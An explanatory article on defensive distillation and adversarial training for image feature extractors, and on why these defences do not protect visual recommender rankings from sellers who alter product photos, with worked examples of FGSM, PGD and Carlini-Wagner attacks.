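# Defensive distillation and adversarial training as protections for image feature extractors, and why they do not secure the rankings built on them

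## What is a feature extractor, and how can a crafted image mislead it?

Defensive distillation and adversarial training are two ways of training a neural network so that small, deliberately computed changes to its input do not alter its output. Researchers developed both for classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "sandal" or "running shoe". Online shops and search services can also use these networks to rank products. They stop the computation shortly before it produces a category and rank products partly by the numbers the network has computed so far. A seller who can change a product's photo can then try to change the product's rank. Training the network by either method may not prevent this, because a ranking uses the network's numbers differently from a classifier.

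A feature extractor is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's feature vector. A visual recommender is a system that uses past interactions and image features to rank items for each user.

### From a photo to 2,048 numbers

A photo of a pair of sandals is resized to 224 by 224 pixels before it enters ResNet50, a widely used image network with fifty layers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layers before it and sets most negative results to zero. The last of these layers produces 2,048 small maps, each recording how strongly one learned visual pattern appears in different parts of the picture. An average-pooling step then replaces each map with its mean, leaving 2,048 numbers. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting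 Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) uses these numbers as an image's feature vector, taken from a ResNet50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

A classifier has one more stage, the head. It multiplies the feature vector φ by a matrix W of learned weights and adds a constant for each class:

z = Wφ + b

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

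probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only three classes and the sandal photo gets a logit of 4 for "sandal", 2 for "running shoe" and 1 for "sock". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities come to 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "sandal".

The recommender takes φ and does not use the logits, the probabilities or the label. The label is computed from φ, so it cannot change unless φ does, but φ can change without changing the label. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, so W maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000, which leaves at least 1,048 independent directions in which a feature vector could move without changing any logit. Movement in those directions may well change a ranker's scores.

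### From features to a ranking

He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, proposed the scoring rule that most of the experiments on this subject use. The name stands for Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking. For one user and one item the score is

s = p·q + θᵀEφ + β

The vector p describes the user's tastes and q describes the item, both learned from past purchases or clicks alone. Their product p·q is large when the two agree. E is a matrix that compresses the long feature vector φ into a short list of visual traits. He and McAuley suggest about 20 traits, and their own feature vectors had 4,096 entries because they came from an older network than ResNet50. The vector θ holds the user's liking for each trait, so θᵀEφ is the visual part of the score. The last term, β, combines several biases: a constant, one number for the user, one for the item, and a visual bias β′ᵀφ for looks that appeal to shoppers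 in general. The constant and the user's number are the same for every item a user sees, so they cancel when items are compared. The visual bias depends on the photo, so the photo affects the score through both θᵀEφ and β′ᵀφ.

This small invented example applies the rule to a user with p = (1, 0.5) and θ = (1, −0.5). Feature vectors have three entries instead of 2,048, and E has the rows (0.5, 0, 0.25) and (0, 1, 0). The visual bias is zero to keep the sums short. The last column shows the same sandal with a photo whose features are close to those of the running shoe.

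| | Running shoe | Sandal | Sandal, altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| φ | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 2, 2) | (1.9, 1.1, 3.8) |
| p·q | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Eφ | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.9, 1.1) |
| θᵀEφ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.35 |
| β | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| s | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.55 |

The altered photo moves the sandal from below the running shoe to just above it in the ranking, although the sandal's purchase history, the user's tastes and every learned parameter are unchanged.

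Platforms accept this risk because images improve their rankings. He and McAuley tested how often the model scored an item that a user had chosen above an item with no recorded interaction. On Amazon's women's clothing, the figure was 78% with image features and 70% for a similar model without them. The gap was wider for items with little purchase history, at 68% against 53%, where random guessing would score 50%. Photos therefore help most with new listings, and the seller fully controls those photos.

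### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, computed to alter a model's output. The altered photo is x′ = x + δ. To say what "small" means, an attacker or a tester picks a norm, a rule for measuring the size of δ, and a perturbation budget ε that the size may not exceed. Two norms matter most here:

L∞ norm: the largest absolute change to any single number in the image

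L2 norm: the square root of the sum of all the squared changes

Anelli and colleagues used L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 on images with values between 0 and 1, so each colour value could change by at most four or eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. Shifting all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an L∞ norm of only 0.016 but an L2 norm of about 6.1, while changing one colour value at one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 under both. A defence that holds under one norm may therefore fail under the other, so a claim of robustness means little without the norm and the budget.

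There are also two ways to pose the attacker's problem. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest δ that makes the network predict a chosen class. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, fixes the budget first and looks for the δ within it that most increases the classifier's loss, which training tries to minimize. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one and is usually harder.

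Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can only query the model or work on a substitute. Substitutes can be effective because adversarial images often transfer from one model to another. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can train their own network, craft images against it, and use them on the victim's. Merra advises designers of defences to assume white-box access, reasoning that a defence which survives it should hold up reasonably well against weaker attackers.

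A visual recommender runs two models in sequence, a feature extractor and a ranker, so what the attacker knows about each must be described separately. In the attack on product photos that Anelli and colleagues studied, the attacker knows everything about the extractor. Merra classes the same family of attacks as black-box because the attacker knows nothing about the ranker except which products are popular.

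### Computing the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the whole perturbation in one step. Write L(x, y) for the loss when the image is x and the class is y. The untargeted version moves every pixel value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss for the correct class y:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The targeted version lowers the loss for the attacker's chosen class t, hence the minus sign:

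x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the list of gradients, one per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each is positive or negative.

Suppose a linear model takes an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂, the logit for "running shoe" minus the logit for "sandal". It outputs "running shoe" when z is above zero. For the image x = (0.5, 0.4), z = 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the label is "sandal". An attacker wants the label "running shoe" and can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.05. With two classes, the loss for the target label is ln(1 + exp(−z)), and its gradient at this image is about (−1.10, 1.65), with signs (−1, +1). Subtracting 0.05 times the signs from x gives x′ = (0.55, 0.35). Now z = 1.10 − 1.05 = 0.05, so the label changes to "running shoe".

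The step raised z by 0.25, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × (2 + 3). This product explains why changes too small to notice can have large effects. In a linear model with 150,528 inputs and weights of absolute value only 0.001, changing each input by 4/255 in the direction given by the gradient would move z by about 2.4, because all the changes push z the same way. Random noise of the same size at each input would typically move z by about 0.006, because nearly all of its pushes cancel.

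A deep network is not linear. Its gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. For a targeted attack with step size α,

x(k) = Clip[ x(k−1) − α·sign(∇ₓL(x(k−1), t)) ]

Here x(k) is the image after k steps, and Clip moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. Merra starts from the clean photo and sets α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. Anelli and colleagues start from random noise inside the budget and take up to ten steps of ε/6, stopping early if the network outputs the target class. In both settings the steps can total more than ε, so the search can reach the edge of the budget and then change direction.

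PGD's extra computation makes it more effective than FGSM. When Anelli and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet50 using images of women's clothing from Amazon and a budget of 4/255, targeted FGSM succeeded 18% of the time and targeted PGD 85%. At 8/255, PGD succeeded every time. Anelli and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower optimisation that keeps the L2 norm of the perturbation small. All of these success rates measure how often the network assigned the label the attacker wanted, but rankings don't use those labels.

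### The seller's attack

The motivating example for this research is a competitor who wants an online shop to recommend more sandals. The competitor sees from the public recommendation lists that running shoes do far better, and computes a targeted perturbation for the sandal photos that makes the extractor's classifier output "running shoe", although shoppers still see sandals. Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) had already tried this with socks instead of sandals in *TAaMR*. Anelli and colleagues chose their pairs of categories using an index of each category's presence in users' top 50 recommendations. For men's products from Amazon, the index was 1.03 for sandals and 4.79 for running shoes before any attack. The other pairs were T-shirts altered to be classified as brassieres and, on the second-hand site Tradesy, suits altered to be classified as trench coats. The gaps in these pairs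 were proportionally similar.

The loss that the competitor minimises includes the target label but not scores or ranks. The competitor is guessing that a photo labelled as a running shoe will also have features similar to a running shoe's, and so receive a similar visual score. The invented numbers in the table above were chosen to show this happening. Other attacks target the features or the predicted score directly.

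How much the attacker must know and control is open to dispute. *Towards Robust Recommenders* (2020) also treats the item's provider as the attacker, and criticises earlier work for assuming access to the recommender's internal representation, which an outsider would not have. This criticism has less force when a shop runs a public pre-trained network, whose weights anyone can download, than when it has trained its own. Anelli and colleagues give their attacker further advantages. The attacker can replace images on the shop's own servers, and the experiment altered a whole category of products, although most sellers would control only some of the sandals on a site. They also stored the altered pictures in a lossless format, since lossy compression such as JPEG can weaken an attack. A shop that re-compresses every upload may therefore be somewhat harder to attack than the one in the experiment.

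The effect of an altered photo also depends on whether it arrives before or after the ranker is trained. In a test-time attack, or evasion, it arrives after training. Only φ changes, while the parameters p, q, θ, E and β′ stay fixed, so the new score follows directly from the rule, as in the last column of the table. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the shop retrains the ranker on data that includes the altered photos. The extractor stays the same, but every learned parameter can change, including those that set the scores of items whose photos were not altered.

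The effect of poisoning on a ranking is harder to predict. VBPR trains on pairs of items, one that a user chose and one that the user did not, and raises the chosen item's score relative to the other's. He and McAuley show that each correction to θ is proportional to E(φ₁ − φ₂), where φ₁ belongs to the chosen item and φ₂ to the other. If a perturbation has given a sandal nearly the same features as a running shoe, this difference is close to zero, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair about the user's visual taste. It must then separate the two products by purchase history, through p, q and the item biases. Retraining could therefore undo part of the seller's gain, or lower the scores of the running shoes because they now resemble sandals with a weaker sales record.

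Anelli and colleagues studied poisoning. They trained each recommender on clean photos, picked the categories, altered the photos and trained a new model on the result. On a working platform, one upload could be a test-time attack on the current ranker and then poison the training data at the next scheduled retraining. An effect measured for one kind of attack may not hold for the other.

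## How does defensive distillation work, and why did it fail?

Defensive distillation adapts a method for making networks smaller. In ordinary distillation, introduced by Hinton and colleagues, a large network assigns class probabilities to the training pictures, and a smaller network learns from those probabilities so that it can run on a device with little computing power. Papernot and colleagues kept the two rounds of training but gave both networks the same architecture, because they wanted to make the network harder to attack. In their tests on handwritten digits, the success rate of an attack fell from about 96% to below 1%. The following year, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made small changes to the attack and raised its success rate back to 96%, as reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The defence had mainly disturbed the softmax, the last step of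 the classifier, which a visual recommender does not use.

### Two rounds of training

The method depends on a small change to the softmax. Before exponentiating, the network divides every logit by a number T, the temperature:

probability of class k = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

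| | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 20 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |

The order of the classes is the same at every temperature, so changing the temperature of a finished network never changes its label.

Papernot and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on pictures with their correct classes, using a softmax at a high temperature T.
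2. Run the teacher on the same pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities, the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the pictures and their soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new pictures.

A soft label holds more information than the name of the correct class. A teacher might give a badly written 7 a probability of 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", showing that the two digits look alike. Training on the hard label "7" instead pushes the probability of "1" towards zero, even if the picture looks much like a 1. Papernot and colleagues argue that soft labels discourage this overconfidence and produce a smoother function, whose output changes less when the picture changes slightly.

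They acknowledge a gap in the argument. The loss in step 3 is lowest when the second network reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so perfect training would yield a copy of the teacher with the same weaknesses. Any gain must therefore come from imperfect training. They have no proof that imperfect training produces a gain, and rely on their experiments.

### How temperature changes the gradient

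Their other argument concerns gradients, which most attacks need. Write F_i for the probability of class i, x_j for one pixel value and g for the sum of exp(z_l/T) over all classes l, so that F_i = exp(z_i/T)/g. Differentiating this fraction gives

∂F_i/∂x_j = (F_i/T) · (∂z_i/∂x_j − Σ_l F_l ∂z_l/∂x_j)

The bracket is the rate at which the logit of class i rises minus the probability-weighted average rate across all the logits. The factor 1/T appears because the softmax receives z/T instead of z. For the same logits, a higher temperature therefore means a smaller gradient. Suppose a pixel affects only the first of the three logits above, at a rate of 1. The bracket is then 1 − F₁, and the gradient of the first probability is 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.223 at T = 1, but 0.350 × 0.650 / 20 = 0.011 at T = 20.

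The finished network runs at temperature T = 1, where the factor 1/T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues expected the low sensitivity to persist because resetting the temperature does not change the trained weights, but they said this needed further formal analysis. The derivation also assumes that the logits are the same at both temperatures, which training does not ensure. A network that divides its logits by 100 during training can produce the same probabilities as an ordinary network if its logits are 100 times as large.

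### The first results

Papernot and colleagues tested two nine-layer networks. One classified MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and the other CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "ship". They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few input values by a large amount, unlike FGSM and PGD, which change nearly all of them slightly. JSMA computes how each input value affects each class, sets the most useful values to an extreme, and repeats until the network outputs the target class. It gives up after changing 112 values, because a person or a detector might notice more. With 100 pictures and nine wrong classes for each, there were 900 attempts per network. The attack succeeded at these rates:

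| Training | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at most 1.37 percentage points on CIFAR10 and by less on MNIST. At T = 20, the CIFAR10 network's accuracy rose from 80.95% to 81.39%.

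The row for T = 1 shows the effect of soft labels without a raised temperature. Soft labels alone gave almost no protection on MNIST, and on CIFAR10 the attack succeeded more often than against the undistilled network. Nearly all of the benefit appeared at higher temperatures, which makes the argument about overconfidence look less important than the one about gradients.

Distillation did make the gradients extremely small. Papernot and colleagues sorted the 10,000 CIFAR10 test pictures by the average size of the gradients an attacker would use. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 pictures and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. After distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 pictures and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. Their claim that the method can reduce gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ comes from this comparison.

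The amount of change that JSMA needed grew much less. The average share of input values it had to alter rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST after distillation, and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR10. An increase by a factor of about nine at most is hard to reconcile with a factor of 10³⁰ if both describe how sensitive the network is. A network that can tell a frog from a ship must change its output somewhere between a picture of one and a picture of the other, so its gradients cannot be tiny everywhere. The factor of 10³⁰ covers only the gradients at the test pictures.

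Papernot and colleagues concluded that the defence would not start an arms race, because an attacker who knew about it had no clear way to adapt.

### Dividing the logits by T

Carlini and Wagner found a way around the defense that took one division. They rebuilt the MNIST experiment at T = 100, the setting that had resisted the attack best, and measured the L1 norm of the logits, which is the sum of the absolute values of a picture's ten logits. It averaged 5.8 in an undistilled network and 482 in the distilled one, about 83 times as much. The values varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457, but the increase is close to the factor of 100 expected if training had cancelled out the temperature.

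If the undistilled network in the earlier example produces the logits (2, 1, 0), a distilled one can produce (200, 100, 0). During training, these are divided by 100, which gives the same probabilities as before: 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. In use, at T = 1, the second class gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the first gets practically 100%. The first logit could fall from 200 to 150 without visibly changing either figure. The gradient of the probabilities is therefore almost zero, although the logits respond to the pixels 100 times as strongly as before. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and soon below that it rounds them to zero. Papernot and colleagues had used 32-bit arithmetic, so many of the gradients in their lowest group were probably products of rounding.

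JSMA has two versions, and large logits defeat both. Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled networks with the version that uses the gradients of the probabilities, which vanish when the logits are large. The version in the original description of JSMA uses the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it treats every change in a logit as equally important. A rise from −100 to −90 leaves a class with practically no probability, while a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading class can change the label. This version may therefore reject a useful pixel because changing it also raises the logit of a class with practically no probability. Distillation enlarges all changes in the logits, including these irrelevant ones.

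Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by T, applied the softmax and used the gradients of the result. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so any picture that fools the rescaled network also fools the unscaled one. The modified attack reached its target class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the picture. It also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100.

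Against a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner claim only that distillation made the network no more secure. The figures suggest that it made the network easier to attack, but they warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks.

The absence of large logits may also explain why label smoothing, a simpler way to make soft labels, failed. Papernot and colleagues had tried replacing the 1 for the correct class with 0.9 and giving every other class the same small value, but JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They thought the method failed because its labels contain no information about which classes resemble each other. But label smoothing also uses no temperature, so nothing in training enlarges the logits a hundredfold.

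### Finding the smallest perturbation

A repaired version of one old attack left open whether distillation might have helped a little, since JSMA makes no claim to find the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks that come much closer to it. For a picture x and a target class t, the main version looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

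‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm and

f(x′) = max( max{z_i(x′) : i ≠ t} − z_t(x′), −κ )

The function f compares the highest logit among the other classes with the logit of the target. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others, and the label changes. With a larger κ, the target's logit must exceed the highest of the others by κ. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and getting a new label, and the attack uses binary search to look for a suitable c. A change of variables keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

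The function f uses logits rather than probabilities, which matters even without distillation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on an ordinary MNIST network. With random target classes, attacks using the gap between logits always succeeded, while those using the same gap between probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. To explain the difference, they moved in a straight line from an original picture to an adversarial one. The target's logit rose almost steadily, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one loss, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the adversarial one. An ordinary softmax already weakens the gradient available to an attacker somewhat, and distillation weakens it further.

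An attack on the logits has no such trouble. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, it multiplies f by 100 too, and a c one hundredth as large restores the balance. Carlini and Wagner added two variants for other ways of measuring δ. One minimises the L0 norm, the number of pixels changed, by repeatedly freezing the pixel that contributes least. The other lowers the L∞ norm by penalising all changes above a gradually falling limit. All three succeeded in 100% of attempts on distilled networks with T = 100. The average size of the perturbation, for random target classes, was:

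| Norm | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR10, undistilled | CIFAR10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That fits the MNIST figures, but on CIFAR10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about four fifths. The larger distances are still tiny. An L∞ norm of 0.023 is about six steps on the scale of 0 to 255, up from about three, and Anelli and colleagues' larger budget for product photos was eight. The second round of training may have had some real effect on CIFAR10, but not enough to stop an attacker.

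Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often at higher temperatures, which Papernot and colleagues had also reported. But the average distance to the nearest adversarial picture that the L2 attack could find had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). If higher temperatures had made the trained networks less sensitive to changes in their input, this distance should have grown.

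They then attacked distilled networks without using those networks' gradients. They computed adversarial pictures on an undefended model and tested them on a second model. When the second model was also undefended, nearly all the pictures transferred once κ, the margin by which the target class's logit exceeded all others on the first model, reached about 20. When the second model was distilled, the same result required a κ of 40. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker could compensate by requiring a larger margin.

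### Gradient masking

Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and four colleagues. The defence makes the gradients at a picture useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial pictures nearby. In the paper's experiments, some of the inventors of defensive distillation found that it blocked an attack on the distilled network's own gradients but did not stop adversarial pictures made with a substitute network. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states the general rule that an attacker can use transfer to evade any defence that obstructs the search for adversarial inputs without correcting the wrong predictions.

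*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's output label and needs no substitute model. For a targeted attack, it starts from any picture that the network already assigns to the target class. It then takes small random steps, each followed by a small move towards the original picture, and keeps a step only if the label stays the same. The picture gradually comes to look like the original, but the network still assigns it to the target class.

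Defensive distillation does not resist the Boundary Attack, because the attack uses only the predicted label, which depends on the order of the logits, whatever their size. Brendel and colleagues report that the attack breaks the defence. Relying on so little information does not weaken the attack much. On an undefended ResNet50, the untargeted version found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a median squared change per colour value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ against 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, although the Carlini-Wagner attack did better on MNIST.

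Gradient masking can also be unintentional. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that label smoothing, when combined with adversarial training, can mask gradients and make a model seem more robust than it is. Masking may stop one attack and not another, so this is consistent with the earlier failure of label smoothing against JSMA.

### The designers' response

Defensive distillation did protect against FGSM. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) attacked MNIST networks with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded 88.03% of the time on the undistilled network and less than 1.5% of the time after distillation at temperature T = 100.

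FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so a small gradient should not hinder it unless the computer rounds that gradient to zero. A zero gradient has no sign, so FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. Carlini and Wagner tried dividing by T, which had made JSMA effective again and should have done the same for FGSM. They found that distillation still worked against FGSM and could not explain why.

FGSM's failure to find adversarial examples is of limited help to a defender. The L∞ attack found adversarial digits on distilled MNIST networks at an average distance of 0.18, well within FGSM's budget of 0.3, but FGSM missed them because it takes a single step in one direction.

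In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method through transfer attacks and better optimisation, and they attributed the second weakness to gradient masking. Their new version drops the high temperature and keeps T = 1 throughout. The first network passes a measure of its own uncertainty to the second.

To obtain this measure, the first network classifies each training picture several times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units on each pass. If the logits barely differ between passes, the network is fairly certain. The uncertainty σ(x) of a picture is the average squared distance of its logits from their mean. The second network has one additional class, for outliers, and learns from these labels:

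correct class: 1 − α·σ(x)/σ_max

outlier class: α·σ(x)/σ_max

All other classes get zero. Here σ_max is the highest uncertainty in the training set, and α is a weight that Papernot and McDaniel set to 0.9. A picture with half the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for "outlier". They hope that adversarial pictures, which lie away from the training data, will end up in the outlier class. An extra term in the loss, based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one, is meant to handle very small perturbations.

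On MNIST, the new version classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network trained for equally long, and mistook fewer than 1% for outliers. The undefended network misclassified between 90.8% and 96.0% of adversarial digits, depending on the attack. For a large fraction of FGSM-type and JSMA perturbations with an L2 norm below 4, the new version either recovered the right digit or flagged an outlier. The Carlini-Wagner attack still evaded it within a narrow range of κ, from 2 to 2.5.

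Papernot and McDaniel also tested for gradient masking. They computed adversarial digits on substitute networks, both defended and undefended, and found that these fooled the new version about as often as direct attacks did. If the defence worked only by hiding gradients, images from undefended substitutes should have fooled it much more often. This is reasonable evidence that the extension avoids the old fault, but weaker evidence of its overall strength. The pair ran all of these tests themselves, on handwritten digits, and describe the evaluation as preliminary. The three attacks also predated the new defence, and the original version had looked just as strong against attacks that predated it.

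Papernot and McDaniel thought the main attraction of defensive distillation was that the defender never has to generate adversarial images. They still suggested combining it with adversarial training, which requires generating them.

### What distillation could do for a feature extractor

A shop could easily distil an extractor that began as a classifier. It would train a ResNet50 twice, remove the head and pass the 2,048 features to its recommender. No direct test of this defence seems to exist, so the case against it rests on the formulas.

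Consider an attacker who wants the features of a sandal photo to resemble those of a running shoe, φ_t. The attacker minimises

‖φ(x + δ) − φ_t‖²

within the budget. The gradient is 2Jᵀ(φ(x + δ) − φ_t), where J is the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. If the attacker also knows the ranker and aims at the score itself, the VBPR rule gives a gradient of Jᵀ(Eᵀθ + β′). Neither expression contains a probability or a temperature. The softmax comes after the features, so its saturation cannot flatten a gradient that never passes through it.

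Distillation could still help indirectly by making the entries of J smaller, but its success against JSMA is no evidence that it does. We can see this by multiplying W and b by 100 in an ordinary trained classifier with logits z = Wφ + b. At T = 100, the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one did at T = 1. At T = 1, its softmax is saturated and its gradients nearly vanish, just as in a distilled network. But the layers before the head are unchanged, so every photo has the same features and an attacker can move them just as far.

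Real training may not reach this solution. It can spread the increase over several layers, and the second network may learn different features from the first. This could be why Carlini and Wagner needed larger perturbations on CIFAR10, although the distance to a change of label cannot show whether the features or the head was responsible. If the features become larger, their raw displacement is also a poor guide to robustness, because a recommender trained on features twice as large can use an E and a β′ half as large and give every product the same score as before. A distilled extractor might therefore be slightly more or less robust than an ordinary one, but the formulas give no reason to expect the temperature to protect it.

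Masking could hinder the seller in the earlier example, who does attack the label, because FGSM and PGD both compute gradients through the softmax. The seller could respond by dividing the logits by T, using the Carlini-Wagner attack, or computing the photo on an undefended network. For the last option, Carlini and Wagner measured only whether labels transfer, and features may transfer less well.

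The outlier class in the extended version is part of the head, so a recommender that discards the head can't use it to flag suspicious photos. A shop could keep the head running and reject flagged photos at upload, but it is also unclear whether this would catch a photo whose features have changed while its label has stayed the same.

Defensive distillation cannot be applied to extractors trained without classes, because they have no softmax whose temperature can be raised. Papernot and colleagues note that the method requires a network that outputs class probabilities, and that extending it beyond classification is not trivial because something else would have to replace those probabilities.

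Researchers could test the main argument without much difficulty by distilling an extractor, attacking its features directly, and comparing the features' displacement and the resulting ranks with those from an undistilled extractor. No published experiment of this kind is easy to find, and reviews of recommender security give conflicting impressions of how much related work there is. *Discussion about Attacks and Defenses for Fair and Robust Recommendation System Design* (2022) says that researchers have rarely studied distillation as a defence, while *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (2023) lists it as one of two common defences. Both use *Enhancing the robustness of neural collaborative filtering systems under malicious attacks* (2018), by Du and colleagues, as an example.

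That study protects a recommender that learns from interactions between users and items, so it involves no photos or image extractor. Its defence combines added randomness with a form of distillation in which the teacher guides the student in stages. The 2023 survey reports that this defence withstood the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the result does not show how much distillation contributed. Randomness alone can interfere with an attacker's gradients, which Brendel and colleagues list among the simple ways to make an attack fail without making the model robust.

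## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it give?

Adversarial training computes perturbed pictures while a network is learning and trains the network to classify them correctly. It has held up much better than defensive distillation against attackers who know which defense is in use, but it protects only some pictures. Researchers usually measure this protection as robust accuracy, the share of test pictures a network classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. On CIFAR10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the best networks now classify about 94% of clean pictures and about 74% of attacked ones correctly.

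### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

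E is the average over pictures x and their correct classes y. The attacker solves the inner maximization, looking for the perturbation δ that gives the network the highest loss on a given picture. The defender then chooses network parameters that keep these worst-case losses low on average, which is the outer minimization. If the loss were close to zero at the worst δ for every picture, no attack within the budget could succeed, because every other permitted δ would give a loss no higher.

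Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network. As δ varies, the loss has many peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but all had nearly the same height. They concluded that PGD probably does about as well as any attack that relies on gradients, although they could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

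In the outer problem, changing the weights θ also changes the worst perturbation δ, so it isn't obvious which way to adjust θ. Danskin's theorem shows that, if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, the defender can find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and update θ using the gradient of the loss at that point. Image networks meet neither condition, because their layers cut off negative values abruptly and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the rule anyway, and the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily during training.

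### One training step

For CIFAR10, a training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and their correct classes.
2. Add random noise to each picture, within the budget of 8/255.
3. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each, in the direction that raises the loss for the correct class, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, still with their correct classes, and adjust the weights to lower it.

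The next batch faces a new attack, computed against the adjusted weights.

The two-pixel model from the first section, z = 2x₁ − 3x₂, illustrates such a step. It outputs "sandal" when z is below zero, and the attack with ε = 0.05 raised z from −0.2 to 0.05 by changing the image (0.5, 0.4) to (0.55, 0.35). The loss for "sandal" is ln(1 + exp(z)), or 0.60 on the clean image and 0.72 on the perturbed one. One gradient step on the perturbed image, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from 2 and −3 to about 1.72 and −3.18. Now z is −0.41 on the clean image, and an attacker can raise it by at most 0.05 × (1.72 + 3.18) = 0.245, to about −0.17, so the label stays "sandal".

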